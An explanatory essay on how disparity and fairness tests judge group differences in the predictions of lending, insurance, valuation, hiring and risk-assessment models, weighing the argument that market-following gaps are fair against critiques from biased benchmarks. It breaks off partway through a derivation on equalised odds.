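# Disparity testing and fairness testing: when a group difference in model predictions reflects the market and when it is unfair

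## What a group difference shows and what calling it unfair adds

Lenders, insurers, employers and property websites use statistical models to predict whether a borrower will repay, how much a driver will claim, how well an applicant will work or what a house will sell for. The predictions often differ on average between groups, such as women and men or Black and White borrowers. A disparity is a difference between groups in the predictions, in the decisions based on them or in the model's errors. In this sense, the word does not imply that the difference is fair or unfair.

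A disparity test estimates a disparity and checks whether it exceeds what chance would produce or a threshold the analyst has set. A fairness test checks whether the disparity meets a stated standard of fair treatment. Both compare a protected group (people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination) with a reference group. For example, users of SolasAI, a software library for disparity testing, commonly compare Black applicants with White applicants and women with men.

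Calling a group difference unfair requires a premise about what a decision maker owes people, and data can't supply that premise. Suppose a bank approves 60% of the applicants in one group and 45% in another. Counting approvals is enough to establish the difference, but to call it unfair, someone has to add that the bank owes both groups the same approval rate, or that it owes the same chance to any two people who would repay equally well. This bank fails the first standard but could still meet the second. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's remark that the rule of treating like cases alike is empty until someone decides which similarities matter. Researchers who propose a fairness measure usually argue from its mathematical properties and rarely explain its moral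 assumptions, as Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) complain in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*.

In 2016 an investigation looked at which neighbourhoods qualified for Amazon's free same-day delivery. In many US cities, the share of Black residents whose neighbourhood qualified was less than half the share of White residents. Amazon answered that it had designed the system around efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), uses the case to raise two questions that remain open even when everyone accepts the numbers, namely whether the disparity is justified and whether it is harmful. Amazon's reply addresses the first question by attributing the gap to a market effect, meaning the part of a group difference that comes from prices, costs, risks or demand outside the model and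 that the model reproduces. On the second question, Barocas and colleagues point out that there would have been no similar outcry if Amazon had favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit. Whether the racial gap does harm depends on the history of segregation around it.

Many tests also need a benchmark, which is the outcome an analyst judges the predictions against, such as the sale price, the insurance claim or the repayment of the loan. Much of the argument over fairness testing is about the benchmark.

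### The common measures

Here ŷ is a model's prediction and y is the benchmark. The few widely used measures fall into two groups, according to whether the analyst needs to know y.

| Measure | Formula | Needs a benchmark? |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean prediction | mean ŷ in protected group − mean ŷ in reference group | No |
| Standardised mean difference | difference in mean prediction ÷ standard deviation of ŷ | No |
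| Adverse impact ratio | approval rate in protected group ÷ approval rate in reference group | No |
| Signed error | mean of (ŷ − y), compared between groups | Yes |
| Absolute error | mean of (ŷ − y) with the minus signs dropped, compared between groups | Yes |
| Percentage error | mean of (ŷ − y) ÷ y, with or without signs, compared between groups | Yes |
| Error-rate gap | difference between groups in the share of good applicants refused, or of bad applicants approved | Yes |
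| Calibration gap | difference between groups in the average outcome of people with the same score | Yes |

The difference in mean prediction is in the same units as the prediction, such as dollars or credit score points, so it is easy to read but hard to compare across models. Dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of the scores' spread, gives a standardised difference, which has no units. According to *What Is disparate impact testing?* (2023), a guide from the consultancy Charles River Associates, some practitioners look more closely at a standardised difference above 0.3, though US financial regulators have set no threshold.

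The adverse impact ratio applies to decisions. If a lender approves 20% of Black applicants and 25% of White applicants, the ratio is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80. In an illustration from CRA, a score cutoff of 600 admits 30% of one group and 50% of the other, for a ratio of 0.60. A different cutoff would change the ratio without changing anyone's score. In US hiring, a ratio below four-fifths has long counted as a warning sign under federal guidelines. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing those guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

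Signed error shows whether predictions are too high or too low. *Error Parity Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) gives the example of a model that sets credit card limits. If the average error is positive for men and negative for women, men receive higher limits than their records warrant and women receive lower ones. Absolute error discards the direction, and Gursoy and Kakadiaris think it is rarely the right choice, because overestimates and underestimates usually have different consequences. Percentage error divides each error by the true value. It suits cases where an error of a given size matters more when the true value is small, but it grows very large as the true value approaches zero and is undefined at zero.

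A yes-or-no decision can be wrong in two ways. With Ŷ = 1 for an approval and Y = 1 for a borrower who would repay, the wrongful refusal rate in group a is P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a), the probability that a borrower in the group who would repay is refused. The wrongful approval rate is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a). An error-rate gap is a difference between groups in either rate. Calibration conditions on the model's score R instead of the outcome Y. A model is calibrated across groups when P(Y = 1 | R = s, A = a) is the same in every group for each score s, so that people with the same score repay equally often. When groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share of each group who would repay, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy both calibration and equal error rates.

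### One model, two neighbourhoods

These measures can give very different results. For example, a model predicts an average value of $300,000 for the homes in one neighbourhood and $240,000 for those in another, where most residents belong to a protected group. The average sale price in each neighbourhood then matches the prediction exactly. Individual predictions are typically off by $15,000 in both places, but the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

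| | Dearer neighbourhood | Cheaper neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | $300,000 | $240,000 |
| Average sale price | $300,000 | $240,000 |
| Average signed error | $0 | $0 |
| Typical miss in dollars | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Typical miss as a share of average price | 5% | 6.25% |

An analyst who compares predictions finds a disparity of $60,000, or 20%, while one who compares signed errors finds none. If the analyst compares the misses as a share of price, they are a quarter larger in the cheaper neighbourhood. All three results are correct. The standardised mean difference also depends on how much home values vary in the area. With a standard deviation of $100,000, the $60,000 gap comes to 0.6, twice the level that draws scrutiny from some practitioners. With a standard deviation of $250,000, it comes to 0.24.

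The right measure depends on how people use the prediction. If two owners each hold a tenth of their home's value, with a mortgage covering the rest, a valuation that is $15,000 too low cuts a $30,000 stake in the more expensive neighbourhood by half and a $24,000 stake in the cheaper one by 62.5%. For these owners, percentage error is the measure that matters. A city that wants to know whether a model systematically underestimates a neighbourhood's prices would look at signed error.

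The same pattern appears in real data. Zhu, Neal and Young (2024), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models*, compared sale prices in Atlanta and Memphis with the output of an automated valuation model (AVM), software that estimates a property's market value from data. They found no systematic difference in signed error between majority-Black and majority-White neighbourhoods, although the average for majority-Black areas of Memphis was slightly below zero. Absolute errors in dollars were smaller in majority-Black neighbourhoods, except for a short period in Atlanta in the early 2000s. As a share of the price, they were much larger: in 2018 the average was 36.3% in majority-Black neighbourhoods and 13.8% in majority-White ones. The gap in average home values, about $128,000 compared with $329,000, explains much of why the dollar and percentage measures can show opposite disparities.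 An auditor who used only one of the three measures could therefore have reported no racial disparity, a disparity in favour of majority-Black areas or a large disparity against them.

We can now suppose that the cheaper homes in the example would have sold for $270,000 if buyers had not discriminated against the neighbourhood. The predictions and sale prices are the same as before, so the signed error against the sale price is still zero. But the predictions are on average $30,000, or about 11%, below the price without discrimination. Half of the $60,000 gap is now due to discrimination and half to other differences between the houses.

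People who agree on every figure can still disagree about whether the model is unfair. Someone who thinks a valuation model should forecast the market accurately will find nothing wrong with it. Someone who thinks a lender should not pass on the effects of other people's discrimination will call the valuations unfair even though the model got both averages right. A third person may object only to the larger percentage error, not to the price level.

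Unlike the other numbers, the $270,000 is not observed, so an analyst would have to estimate what buyers would have paid in a market that does not exist. Zhu and colleagues distinguish a property's sale price under current market conditions, which an AVM predicts, from its true value. The racial gap in housing wealth raises the question of true value, which may be very different from the sale price given the history of structural racism. They used sale prices as the benchmark for their own audit and recommended that later research move towards the harder question of true value. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes a similar problem beyond housing: if an earlier system's discriminatory judgements produced the benchmark outcomes, an improvement in a fairness measure does not show that anyone has received justice.

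### Chance and size

The housing example assumed that the averages were exact. In practice, disparities are measured from samples, which can show a gap where the underlying process has none. Cascio and Aguinis, citing a 1987 decision of a US appeals court, list three possible causes of a disparity in pass or acceptance rates: unlawful discrimination, a legitimate cause, or chance. A test of statistical significance addresses only chance.

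Take the bank that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other. The adverse impact ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75, and it stays 0.75 however many people apply. The usual test divides the gap by the amount that sampling would make it vary if both groups really had the same approval rate:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall approval rate, which is 52.5% when the groups are the same size. With 200 people in each group, z is 0.15 ÷ 0.050, or about 3.0. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about three times in a thousand. With 20 people in each group, z is 0.15 ÷ 0.158, or about 0.95, and chance alone would produce such a gap roughly one time in three. US legal and regulatory practice generally treats a gap as statistically significant if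 chance would produce it less than one time in twenty, so the disparity is significant at the first bank but not at the second.

Twenty people per group is too few to tell whether the second bank treats the groups alike. Its data are compatible with a true gap of about 46 percentage points against the second group, and also with one of about 16 points in that group's favour. Yet some published fairness tests treat a failure to find a difference as proof of fairness. Gursoy and Kakadiaris compare the whole distribution of a model's errors between groups and declare the system fair if the test cannot reject the hypothesis that the distributions match. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) similarly defines a violation of equal rates as a statistically significant departure from them. Such a rule, applied to approval rates, would label the bank with 20 applicants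 per group fair and the bank with 200 unfair, even though their approval rates are identical. It also builds in the moral premise that the groups are entitled to equal rates, because it tests for equality and calls a significant departure a "violation".

In large data sets, by contrast, even a "virtually unnoticeable" disparity may be statistically significant, according to a US Labor Department office's warning relayed by SIOP, the professional society of industrial and organisational psychologists. Analysts therefore assess practical significance separately, which the same office defines as whether a disparity "reflects meaningful harm to the disfavored group". Under the hiring guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a gap too small to meet the usual threshold can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

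SolasAI analyses a sample of US mortgages from 2018, treating a low-priced loan as the favourable outcome. In the sample, 88.1% of women and 89.4% of men got one, a ratio of 0.986. With more than 10,000 borrowers, that difference is barely statistically significant. The gap between Native American and White borrowers was more than three times as large, at 4.7 percentage points, but with only 94 Native American borrowers it was not statistically significant. Among Black borrowers, 79.7% got a low-priced loan, compared with 90.9% of White borrowers, a ratio of 0.877. Chance could not plausibly explain that gap, but the software labels it as not practically significant because the ratio is above the example's threshold of 0.80.

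At a threshold of 0.90, which some practitioners use, the labels would change for both Black borrowers and Hispanic borrowers, whose ratio with non-Hispanic borrowers was 0.853. SolasAI offers no guidance on which threshold is right and refers users to their lawyers and compliance staff. That is sensible for a software company, but a "No" in the results table still depends on a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. A disparity test with a practical threshold is purely descriptive only if nobody reads that "No" as a finding that the model is fair.

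### Gaps that may be fair and equal rates that may not be

A gap that is not due to chance may still be unobjectionable. In an example from Grazioso and colleagues, a disease is more common in one sex, so clinicians have no reason to want a model that predicts it equally often in men and women. Forcing the predicted rates to be equal would mean missing cases in one sex or falsely predicting them in the other.

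In credit, CRA notes that gaps in scores may simply reflect differences in objective risk factors, and it constructs an example in which the model favours the group with the lower approval rate. CRA sorts applicants into ten bands by score and compares default rates within each band. The group with the lower approval rate defaults more often in every band, with rates of 65% against 55% in the fifth band from the bottom and 20% against 15% in the top band. The score therefore understates that group's risk, and a lender who relies on it takes more risk on the group's members than on other applicants with the same score. The group's adverse impact ratio may still be below 0.8.

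This is a good reason not to infer unfairness from an approval gap alone, but it is not conclusive, because it assumes that lenders owe people only equal treatment at equal risk of default. If past injustice raised the group's risk, that assumption is what is in dispute. Under what Hertweck and colleagues call the most natural moral rule, equal rates are required if and only if unjust social disparities or measurement errors have caused the groups to differ in the features the model uses. Judging whether the lender's gap is unfair under this rule would require knowing where the risk came from, which approval and default data alone cannot show.

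Equal selection rates don't show that a process is fair, either. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and the company hires 20 from each. In the first group it reads the applications, and 18 of its 20 hires are qualified. In the second it picks at random, and about 10 are. The adverse impact ratio is 1.0, meaning the hiring rates are equal, but a qualified applicant has a 36% chance of a job in the first group and a 20% chance in the second. The second group's hires will also do worse on average, leaving a poor track record for the next manager or model to learn from.

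Equal rates for broad groups can also hide unequal rates within them. Suppose a lender approves 60% of Black men, 40% of Black women, 40% of White men and 60% of White women, with equal numbers of each. Black and White applicants both have an approval rate of 50%, as do men and women, so separate tests on race and sex show no difference. Yet the approval rate for Black women is 20 percentage points lower than for White women or Black men. Computer scientists call this fairness gerrymandering. Grazioso and colleagues explain that it is hard to check for because the number of subgroups multiplies with every added trait, and many of them soon have too few people for a reliable estimate.

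There is some evidence that hidden disparities occur in practice. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that Sariola and colleagues (2026) resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The outcome appeared equal on traditional measures, but an absolute disparity of about 10% remained when they checked it with data from audit studies. In these studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership. Audit data can reveal such a gap because the researchers know that the applicants are equally qualified, whereas ordinary hiring records contain only the employer's judgment of who was good enough.

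An analyst computes all the measures in the table above from records of predictions, group membership and, where needed, outcomes. Barocas and colleagues stress that such records don't show the mechanism behind a disparity. A difference in acceptance rates may come from a manager's spite towards one group, or from inequality elsewhere in society that gives the other group an advantage before anyone applies. Barocas and colleagues consider both concerning, but in the second case the source of the discrimination may be outside the manager's control.

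## The case that a gap which follows the market is not unfair

On one view, a model built to predict a price or a risk works as it should when its predictions match real differences between groups. If one group defaults more often or owns cheaper homes, an accurate model will produce a disparity whose causes lie outside the model. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, make this case mainly with criminal justice data. They accept that past discrimination helped produce the group differences in those data, but they think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair "for accurately identifying existing statistical patterns". They separate the statistical problem of estimating risk from the policy problem of deciding what to do about it, and think a builder who alters the estimate to reach a social goal confuses the two.

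This view has strong institutional support in insurance. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024), a professional association, told Washington DC's insurance regulator that a higher average premium for one group is not in itself a harm, in either law or actuarial practice. *Drivers of Discrimination* (2020), a statement to Congress from NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, opposes broad bans on rating tools that predict claims.

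*Algorithmic Fairness in Lending*, by the data scientist Andrew Green, describes critics of approval-rate tests who say that credit models need not correct society's inequities. Green, who used to work at the US consumer finance regulator, doesn't name these critics and only partly agrees with them, since he wants lenders to act on large approval gaps. He is closer to their view on automated valuation. A valuation that is too high or too low can affect buyers and sellers differently, so he thinks the main fairness concern there is probably whether the model is equally accurate for each group.

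### Equal premiums for equal risks

Insurers have made this view a working rule. Under the Casualty Actuarial Society's ratemaking principles, quoted in *A Practical Guide to Navigating Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Leong, Moncher and Jordan, 2024), a rate is fair if it soundly estimates the expected future costs of covering that customer. In insurance, "discrimination" just means telling risks apart. Under the model law of the US state insurance commissioners, it becomes unfair when price differences "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". The reinsurer Gen Re defines unfair discrimination more simply as treating the same risks differently. *Defining Discrimination in Insurance* (Chibanda, 2022) traces the idea to the 1940s and cites a 1951 Arkansas court opinion against charging different rates for essentially the same hazard.

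To apply the rule, an insurer first estimates what each driver will cost. Suppose a low-risk driver has a 4% chance each year of a $7,500 claim, and a high-risk driver has an 8% chance. Their expected claims are $300 and $600. With $100 of expenses per policy, the premiums are $400 and $700, and every driver with the same expected cost pays the same amount.

Suppose that 80% of the reference group and 50% of the protected group are low-risk. The average premium is $460 in the reference group and $550 in the protected group. That is a disparity of $90, or about 20%, but no one pays more than another driver with the same expected cost. If the groups are the same size and the insurer charges everyone $505 instead, the disparity disappears, but each low-risk driver, including half of the protected group, overpays by $105.

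Chibanda gives the example of car insurance. Young drivers pay more, so a minority group that is younger than the general population will pay more on average. Actuaries call this disproportionate impact, and it can occur without unfair discrimination. An insurer can also discriminate unfairly without causing disproportionate impact, for example by charging owners of red cars more, with no evidence that they cost more to insure, when every racial group is equally likely to own one.

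The rule does not forbid an insurer from pricing by race if race predicts costs. Chibanda notes that neither the 1945 federal law behind the standard nor the model act of 1947 barred insurers from setting rates by a protected trait. Anyone who thinks such pricing is wrong needs a further principle, and many legislatures have supplied one. Leong and colleagues note that several US states and the European Union forbid car insurers to price by gender even where the data show that costs differ. Some customers then pay more than their expected losses imply and others pay less, which can seem unfair to an actuary. But Leong and colleagues accept that fairness is not purely mathematical and that society decides what it requires.

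Washington DC's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) collected data that partly test the actuarial claim. For policies from 2019 and 2020, DISB's *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2024) gives these averages, with race inferred from names and addresses:

| | Black drivers | White drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average premium | $1,024 | $710 | $314 |
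| Average losses | $612 | $256 | $355 |
| Losses per dollar of premium | $0.60 | $0.36 | $0.24 |

Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much as White drivers and generated 2.38 times the losses. Part of every premium covers expenses, so the two ratios don't have to match. But the gap in losses is larger than the gap in premiums even in dollars, so on these figures insurers did not overcharge Black drivers as a group. In a draft of the study, DISB concluded that "a difference in premiums by race is not sufficient to establish bias". In the main text of the final version, DISB omits that sentence and says it also has an interest in racially equitable premiums. The Consumer Federation of America's *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024) quotes the federation's insurance director, who calls the findings "marketplace unfairness".

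These averages support the insurers' case but don't settle it, because the actuarial rule applies to individuals. An insurer could overcharge low-risk Black drivers while undercharging high-risk ones. In a larger set of policies, DISB found a premium gap of $326, which fell to $271 after it adjusted for age, driving record and several other factors. The American Academy of Actuaries replied that the adjustment left out other things that affect premiums, including deductibles, annual mileage and vehicle type. Without those factors, we can't tell from the $271 gap whether drivers with equal risk paid equal premiums.

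### Why accurate predictions differ between groups

The base-rate argument is simple mathematics. Write r(x) for the true probability that a person with characteristics x defaults, reoffends or makes a claim. The average of r(x) over a group equals the group's base rate:

mean of r(x) in group a = P(Y = 1 | A = a)

If two groups have different base rates, an accurate model's average predictions for them must differ by the same amount, whatever characteristics the model uses. Better data help a model separate the safe members of a group from the risky ones, but they don't change the group's average.

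Corbett-Davies and Goel apply this to Broward County, Florida, where courts used a risk score called COMPAS. About 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants were rearrested for violent offences. A model that predicted an average of 16.5% for both groups would understate the Black rearrest rate by 4.5 percentage points and overstate the White rate by the same amount. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that arrests are an imperfect record of crime, but they cite evidence that arrests for violence are less racially skewed than arrests for drugs.

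### Infra-marginality

Most people would accept that a lender treats applicants alike if it holds them all to the same standard of risk. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $9,000 on a default. A loan with default probability r is worth making when

(1 − r) × $1,000 > r × $9,000

which means when r is below 10%. A lender that uses this cutoff for everyone applies what Corbett-Davies and Goel call a threshold rule. Even so, approval rates, repayment rates and error rates will usually differ between groups. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because such averages include people well inside the cutoff, while only decisions about people near it reveal the standard.

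Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, illustrate the problem with police searches. In their example, White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers apply the same threshold to both groups, searching anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of searches of White drivers but only 50% of searches of Black drivers, which makes it look as if they use a lower threshold for Black drivers.

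The same thing happens in lending. Take 100 applicants from each group and the 10% cutoff:

| | Reference group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants under the cutoff | 80, each with a 2% default risk | 50, each with an 8% default risk |
| Applicants over the cutoff | 20, each with a 20% default risk | 50, each with a 20% default risk |
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% |
| Repayment rate among borrowers | 98% | 92% |
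| Wrongful refusal rate | 17% | 47% |

The adverse impact ratio is 50 ÷ 80 = 0.625, which suggests bias against the protected group. The economist Gary Becker proposed a different check, the outcome test, which compares how often each group's approved borrowers repay. If one group's borrowers repay more often, the lender may be accepting only that group's exceptionally good applicants. Here the outcome test would suggest bias against the reference group, but both tests are wrong, because this lender is not biased against either group.

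Infra-marginality doesn't rule out discrimination, though. Simoiu and colleagues construct two police forces with identical statistics. Each searches 71% of "red" drivers and finds contraband in 39% of those searches, and searches 64% of "blue" drivers and finds contraband in 44%. One force searches red drivers once suspicion reaches 30% and blue drivers once it reaches 35%, so it discriminates against red drivers. The other uses thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so it discriminates against blue drivers. Someone who sees only the search and success rates can't tell which force is which.

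Simoiu and colleagues therefore designed a threshold test, which jointly estimates each group's cutoff and risk distribution. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test can mislead in practice as well as in theory. The threshold test has its own assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions and how they vary between police departments. An auditor of an algorithmic lender can often skip estimating the cutoff because it is on record, but the scores on either side of it may still be wrong.

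### What goes wrong when someone adjusts the predictions

People who hold this view also warn that adjustments hurt those they are meant to help. To approve 80% of both groups in the table, the lender would have to make loans to 30 protected-group applicants with a 20% default risk. It would expect to lose $1,000 on each loan (0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $9,000). About six of the 30 would default and damage their credit records, while the other 24 would repay. Green agrees that loans to people with a clearly high risk of default are bad for lender and borrower, but he says efforts to widen access mostly reach people near the cutoff, who will probably repay. Whether the 30 applicants are better off overall depends on how much a loan benefits a borrower and how much a default harms one, and the lender's profit calculation includes neither.

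Mispriced collateral is a similar worry. The homes in the earlier example sell for $240,000 but would have sold for $270,000 without discrimination by buyers. If a valuation model valued one at $270,000 and a lender lent 90% of that, the loan would be $243,000, or $3,000 more than the house would sell for. An owner who had to sell would owe the difference, and after a default the lender could not recover the whole loan from the sale. However, neither Green nor Corbett-Davies and Goel measure defaults or losses at a lender that adjusted its predictions for fairness.

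The best numbers come from other fields. Corbett-Davies and Goel assume that judges in Broward County should detain defendants with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. Judges would need cutoffs of about 17% for White defendants and 31% for Black defendants to equalise the rate at which they detain people who would not have reoffended. (One sentence of the 2018 text reverses these figures, but the discussion after it makes sense only in this order.) Judges would then detain some fairly low-risk White defendants and release some high-risk Black defendants, whose own communities would bear most of the danger.

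Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, find the same pattern in diabetes screening. They trained risk models on survey data from 18,000 Americans and assumed that screening benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. That cutoff selects 76% of White patients and 93% of Asian patients. Equal screening rates would require cutoffs of about 1% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients, so some White patients would be tested needlessly and some Asian patients would miss screening that would benefit them.

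This is good evidence that equal rates can harm members of every group, but it comes from models, not from patients whose screening changed. It also applies poorly to credit. A patient and a doctor both want the test to go to people who need it, whereas an applicant with a 20% default risk may want a loan that the lender doesn't want to make.

Insurers fear anti-selection, in which low-risk customers leave because they are overpaying. In the earlier example, if half the low-risk drivers gave up their $505 policies, the average cost of the remaining drivers would rise to about $556, and more low-risk drivers would leave as the price rose. Gen Re considers risk-based pricing crucial to voluntary private insurance. But it also reports that mandatory unisex pricing, in force across the European Union since the end of 2012, caused no significant change in customers' behaviour, because men and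 women both need cover. Gen Re gives no figures, but it has no obvious motive to understate the harm.

Industry groups make broader claims. Robert Gordon, in *House Financial Services Subcommittee Issues Testimony*, argued on behalf of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) that accurate prices help society recognise and address the true costs of risk. PIA West's *Insurance Price Regulation* (2025) promotes an APCIA report that blames overregulation for major problems in insurance markets, but that report is about price controls in general, so it offers little evidence about fairness adjustments. Overall, the evidence that adjustment shifts costs from some customers to others is strong, since that is nearly true by definition, but there is much weaker evidence that it stops markets from working.

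### Calibrated scores and redlining

A lender accused of bias can reply that its scores are calibrated, so a given score means the same risk in every group. Some models are not calibrated. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, compared with more than 60% for men with the same score. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a model may have to take sex into account to treat women fairly, and note that Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men.

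But Corbett-Davies and Goel also supply the strongest objection to calibration as a defence. They imagine a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and does so by scoring people on their postcode alone. For example, suppose that 100 Black and 100 White applicants live in two postcodes, Northside and Southside, with 80 of the Black applicants and 20 of the White ones in Southside. Everyone in Northside has a 5% default risk. In Southside, half of each racial group has a 5% risk and the other half 25%, for an average of 15%.

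A model that uses only postcodes gives every Northside applicant a score of 5% and every Southside applicant a score of 15%. These scores are calibrated, because Black and White applicants with the same score default equally often. With a 10% cutoff, the bank refuses every Southside applicant. If the model also used income and credit history, the bank could identify the safe half of them.

| | Postcode only | Postcode, income and credit history |
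|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 20% | 60% |
| White applicants approved | 80% | 90% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Calibrated across groups? | Yes | Yes |

The cruder model turns away 40 creditworthy Black applicants and 10 creditworthy White ones, and a calibration test would not detect this. The example resembles redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, although historical redlining was more openly racial. Chibanda quotes a US Federal Housing Administration manual that warned underwriters about "inharmonious racial groups". An inexperienced model builder could accidentally produce the same result by leaving out useful variables.

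Leaving out information can improve a model's results on other tests. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the risk scores of Black defendants less informative by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together. This lowered the wrongful detention rate for Black defendants to the rate for White defendants, but the scores then ranked Black defendants by risk barely better than chance.

Defenders of this view reply to the redlining objection that builders should use all the available data that help to predict the outcome. The postcode-only bank gives up 50 loans with an expected profit of $500 each, or $25,000 in total. Becker called it taste-based discrimination when a bank forgoes profit to avoid a group, and he also applied the term to people who act out of ignorance. On this account, the bank's fault is that it predicts risk badly, which is consistent with the view that a gap which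 follows the market is not unfair. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) supports this view mathematically. It proves that, within a margin and for well-behaved data, a more accurate classifier comes closer to holding everyone to a single threshold, and that the same result holds within each group.

The reply is convincing when a bank ignores data it already has, but less so when information is expensive. The $25,000 comes to $250 for each of the 100 Southside applicants. If checking an applicant's income and credit history cost $300, a bank that cared only about profit would keep using postcodes, and 50 creditworthy people would still go without loans. Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise that better data cost money and want policymakers to weigh the costs and benefits for every group. That is sensible, but it means a lender can't use accuracy and profit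 alone to decide how much information it has a duty to collect about its applicants.

Extra variables can also act partly as stand-ins for group membership. Chibanda describes a 2007 study in which the US Federal Trade Commission found that credit-based insurance scores predicted claims within racial groups, so the scores were not merely a stand-in for race. But their predictive power shrank once the Commission controlled for race, ethnicity and income.

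Using all the data helps only if the benchmark records what the decision maker wants to know. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes, then compared its scores with a measure that included blood tests. The model underestimated risk in every group, and by more for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably in part because they have less access to doctors. Corbett-Davies and Goel think this is less of a problem in lending, because a missed payment is the event a lender wants to predict. That argument is weaker for a house's sale price if discrimination by buyers helped to set it.

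## The case that a gap can be unfair even when predictions match the market

Critics of the market defence accept that a model can predict the market accurately, but object that market outcomes carry the effects of past and present discrimination. A model that reproduces those outcomes passes these effects on to the people who were wronged, and may make them worse. The legal scholar Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, separates forces that bias the data from forces that bias the facts. If police arrest one group more readily for the same offence, arrest records make its members look riskier than they are, which better data can correct. If one group goes to worse schools, its members may really have fewer skills, and accurate data will still show the gap.

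### Accuracy depends on the benchmark

A model can only be accurate about the outcome its builder chose to predict. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues that this outcome, the output variable, always stands in for something nobody can measure directly. An employer wants people who will do the job well but has no data on how each applicant would perform, so the builder may train the model to find applicants who resemble past hires. If managers used to pass over good candidates from one group, a model that predicts their choices perfectly will pass over such candidates too.

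Cofone concludes that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Suppose that 30% of released defendants in each of two groups reoffend, and that police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group but only 40% in the other. An accurate model of rearrest would give the groups average risks of 24% and 12%. If a court raised the 12% to 24%, the model would become worse at predicting rearrest but better at predicting reoffending. More arrest records wouldn't help, because they would only make the 12% estimate more precise.

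Researchers disagree about how misleading real arrest data are. Some criminologists cited by Cofone estimate that Black suspects in the US are on average more than twice as likely as White suspects to be arrested, while others put the gap between 9% and 22%. Cofone argues that the disparity appears across types of arrest, including the arrests for violence that Corbett-Davies and Goel rely on.

Cofone's argument refutes the claim that increasing fairness always reduces accuracy. It doesn't show that any particular adjustment improves accuracy, since that depends on the direction and size of the error in the benchmark. The argument is also weaker when the benchmark is a missed loan payment.

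### Disparity amplification

The computer scientists Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, give the distinction a mathematical form. They separate the construct Y′, which is the quantity that really matters, from the observed benchmark Y and the prediction Ŷ. One of their examples is a university that wants students who will succeed. Success is vague, so the university trains its model to predict graduation within six years. Some groups may include more people who take longer but succeed in the end. With invented figures:

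| | Reference group | Protected group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed in the end (Y′) | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Graduate within six years (Y) | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Predicted to succeed by a model that predicts Y perfectly (Ŷ) | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

A model exhibits disparity amplification when the gap in its outputs is larger than the gap in the construct. For a yes-or-no prediction and two groups, A = 0 and A = 1, that means

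|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = 1)|

The university's model amplifies the disparity, because 20 is more than 10, even though it never makes a mistake about six-year graduation.

Analysts usually cannot measure the construct, Y′, so they have to make an assumption about it. Yeom and Tschantz take two such assumptions from earlier work by Friedler and colleagues. Under "We're All Equal", the groups do not differ in the construct, so any gap in the predictions is amplification. The only way to avoid it is demographic parity, meaning equal rates of favourable predictions. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the benchmark records the construct correctly, and the matching test is equalised odds, which requires equal rates of wrongful refusal and equal rates of wrongful approval.

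The proof for equalised odds is short in the yes-or-no case. Suppose a model approves a share t of the people who would succeed and a share f of those who would not, and that both shares are the same in each group. If b is a group's base rate, its approval rate is f + (t − f)b. It follows that

gap in approval rates = |t − f| × gap in base rates

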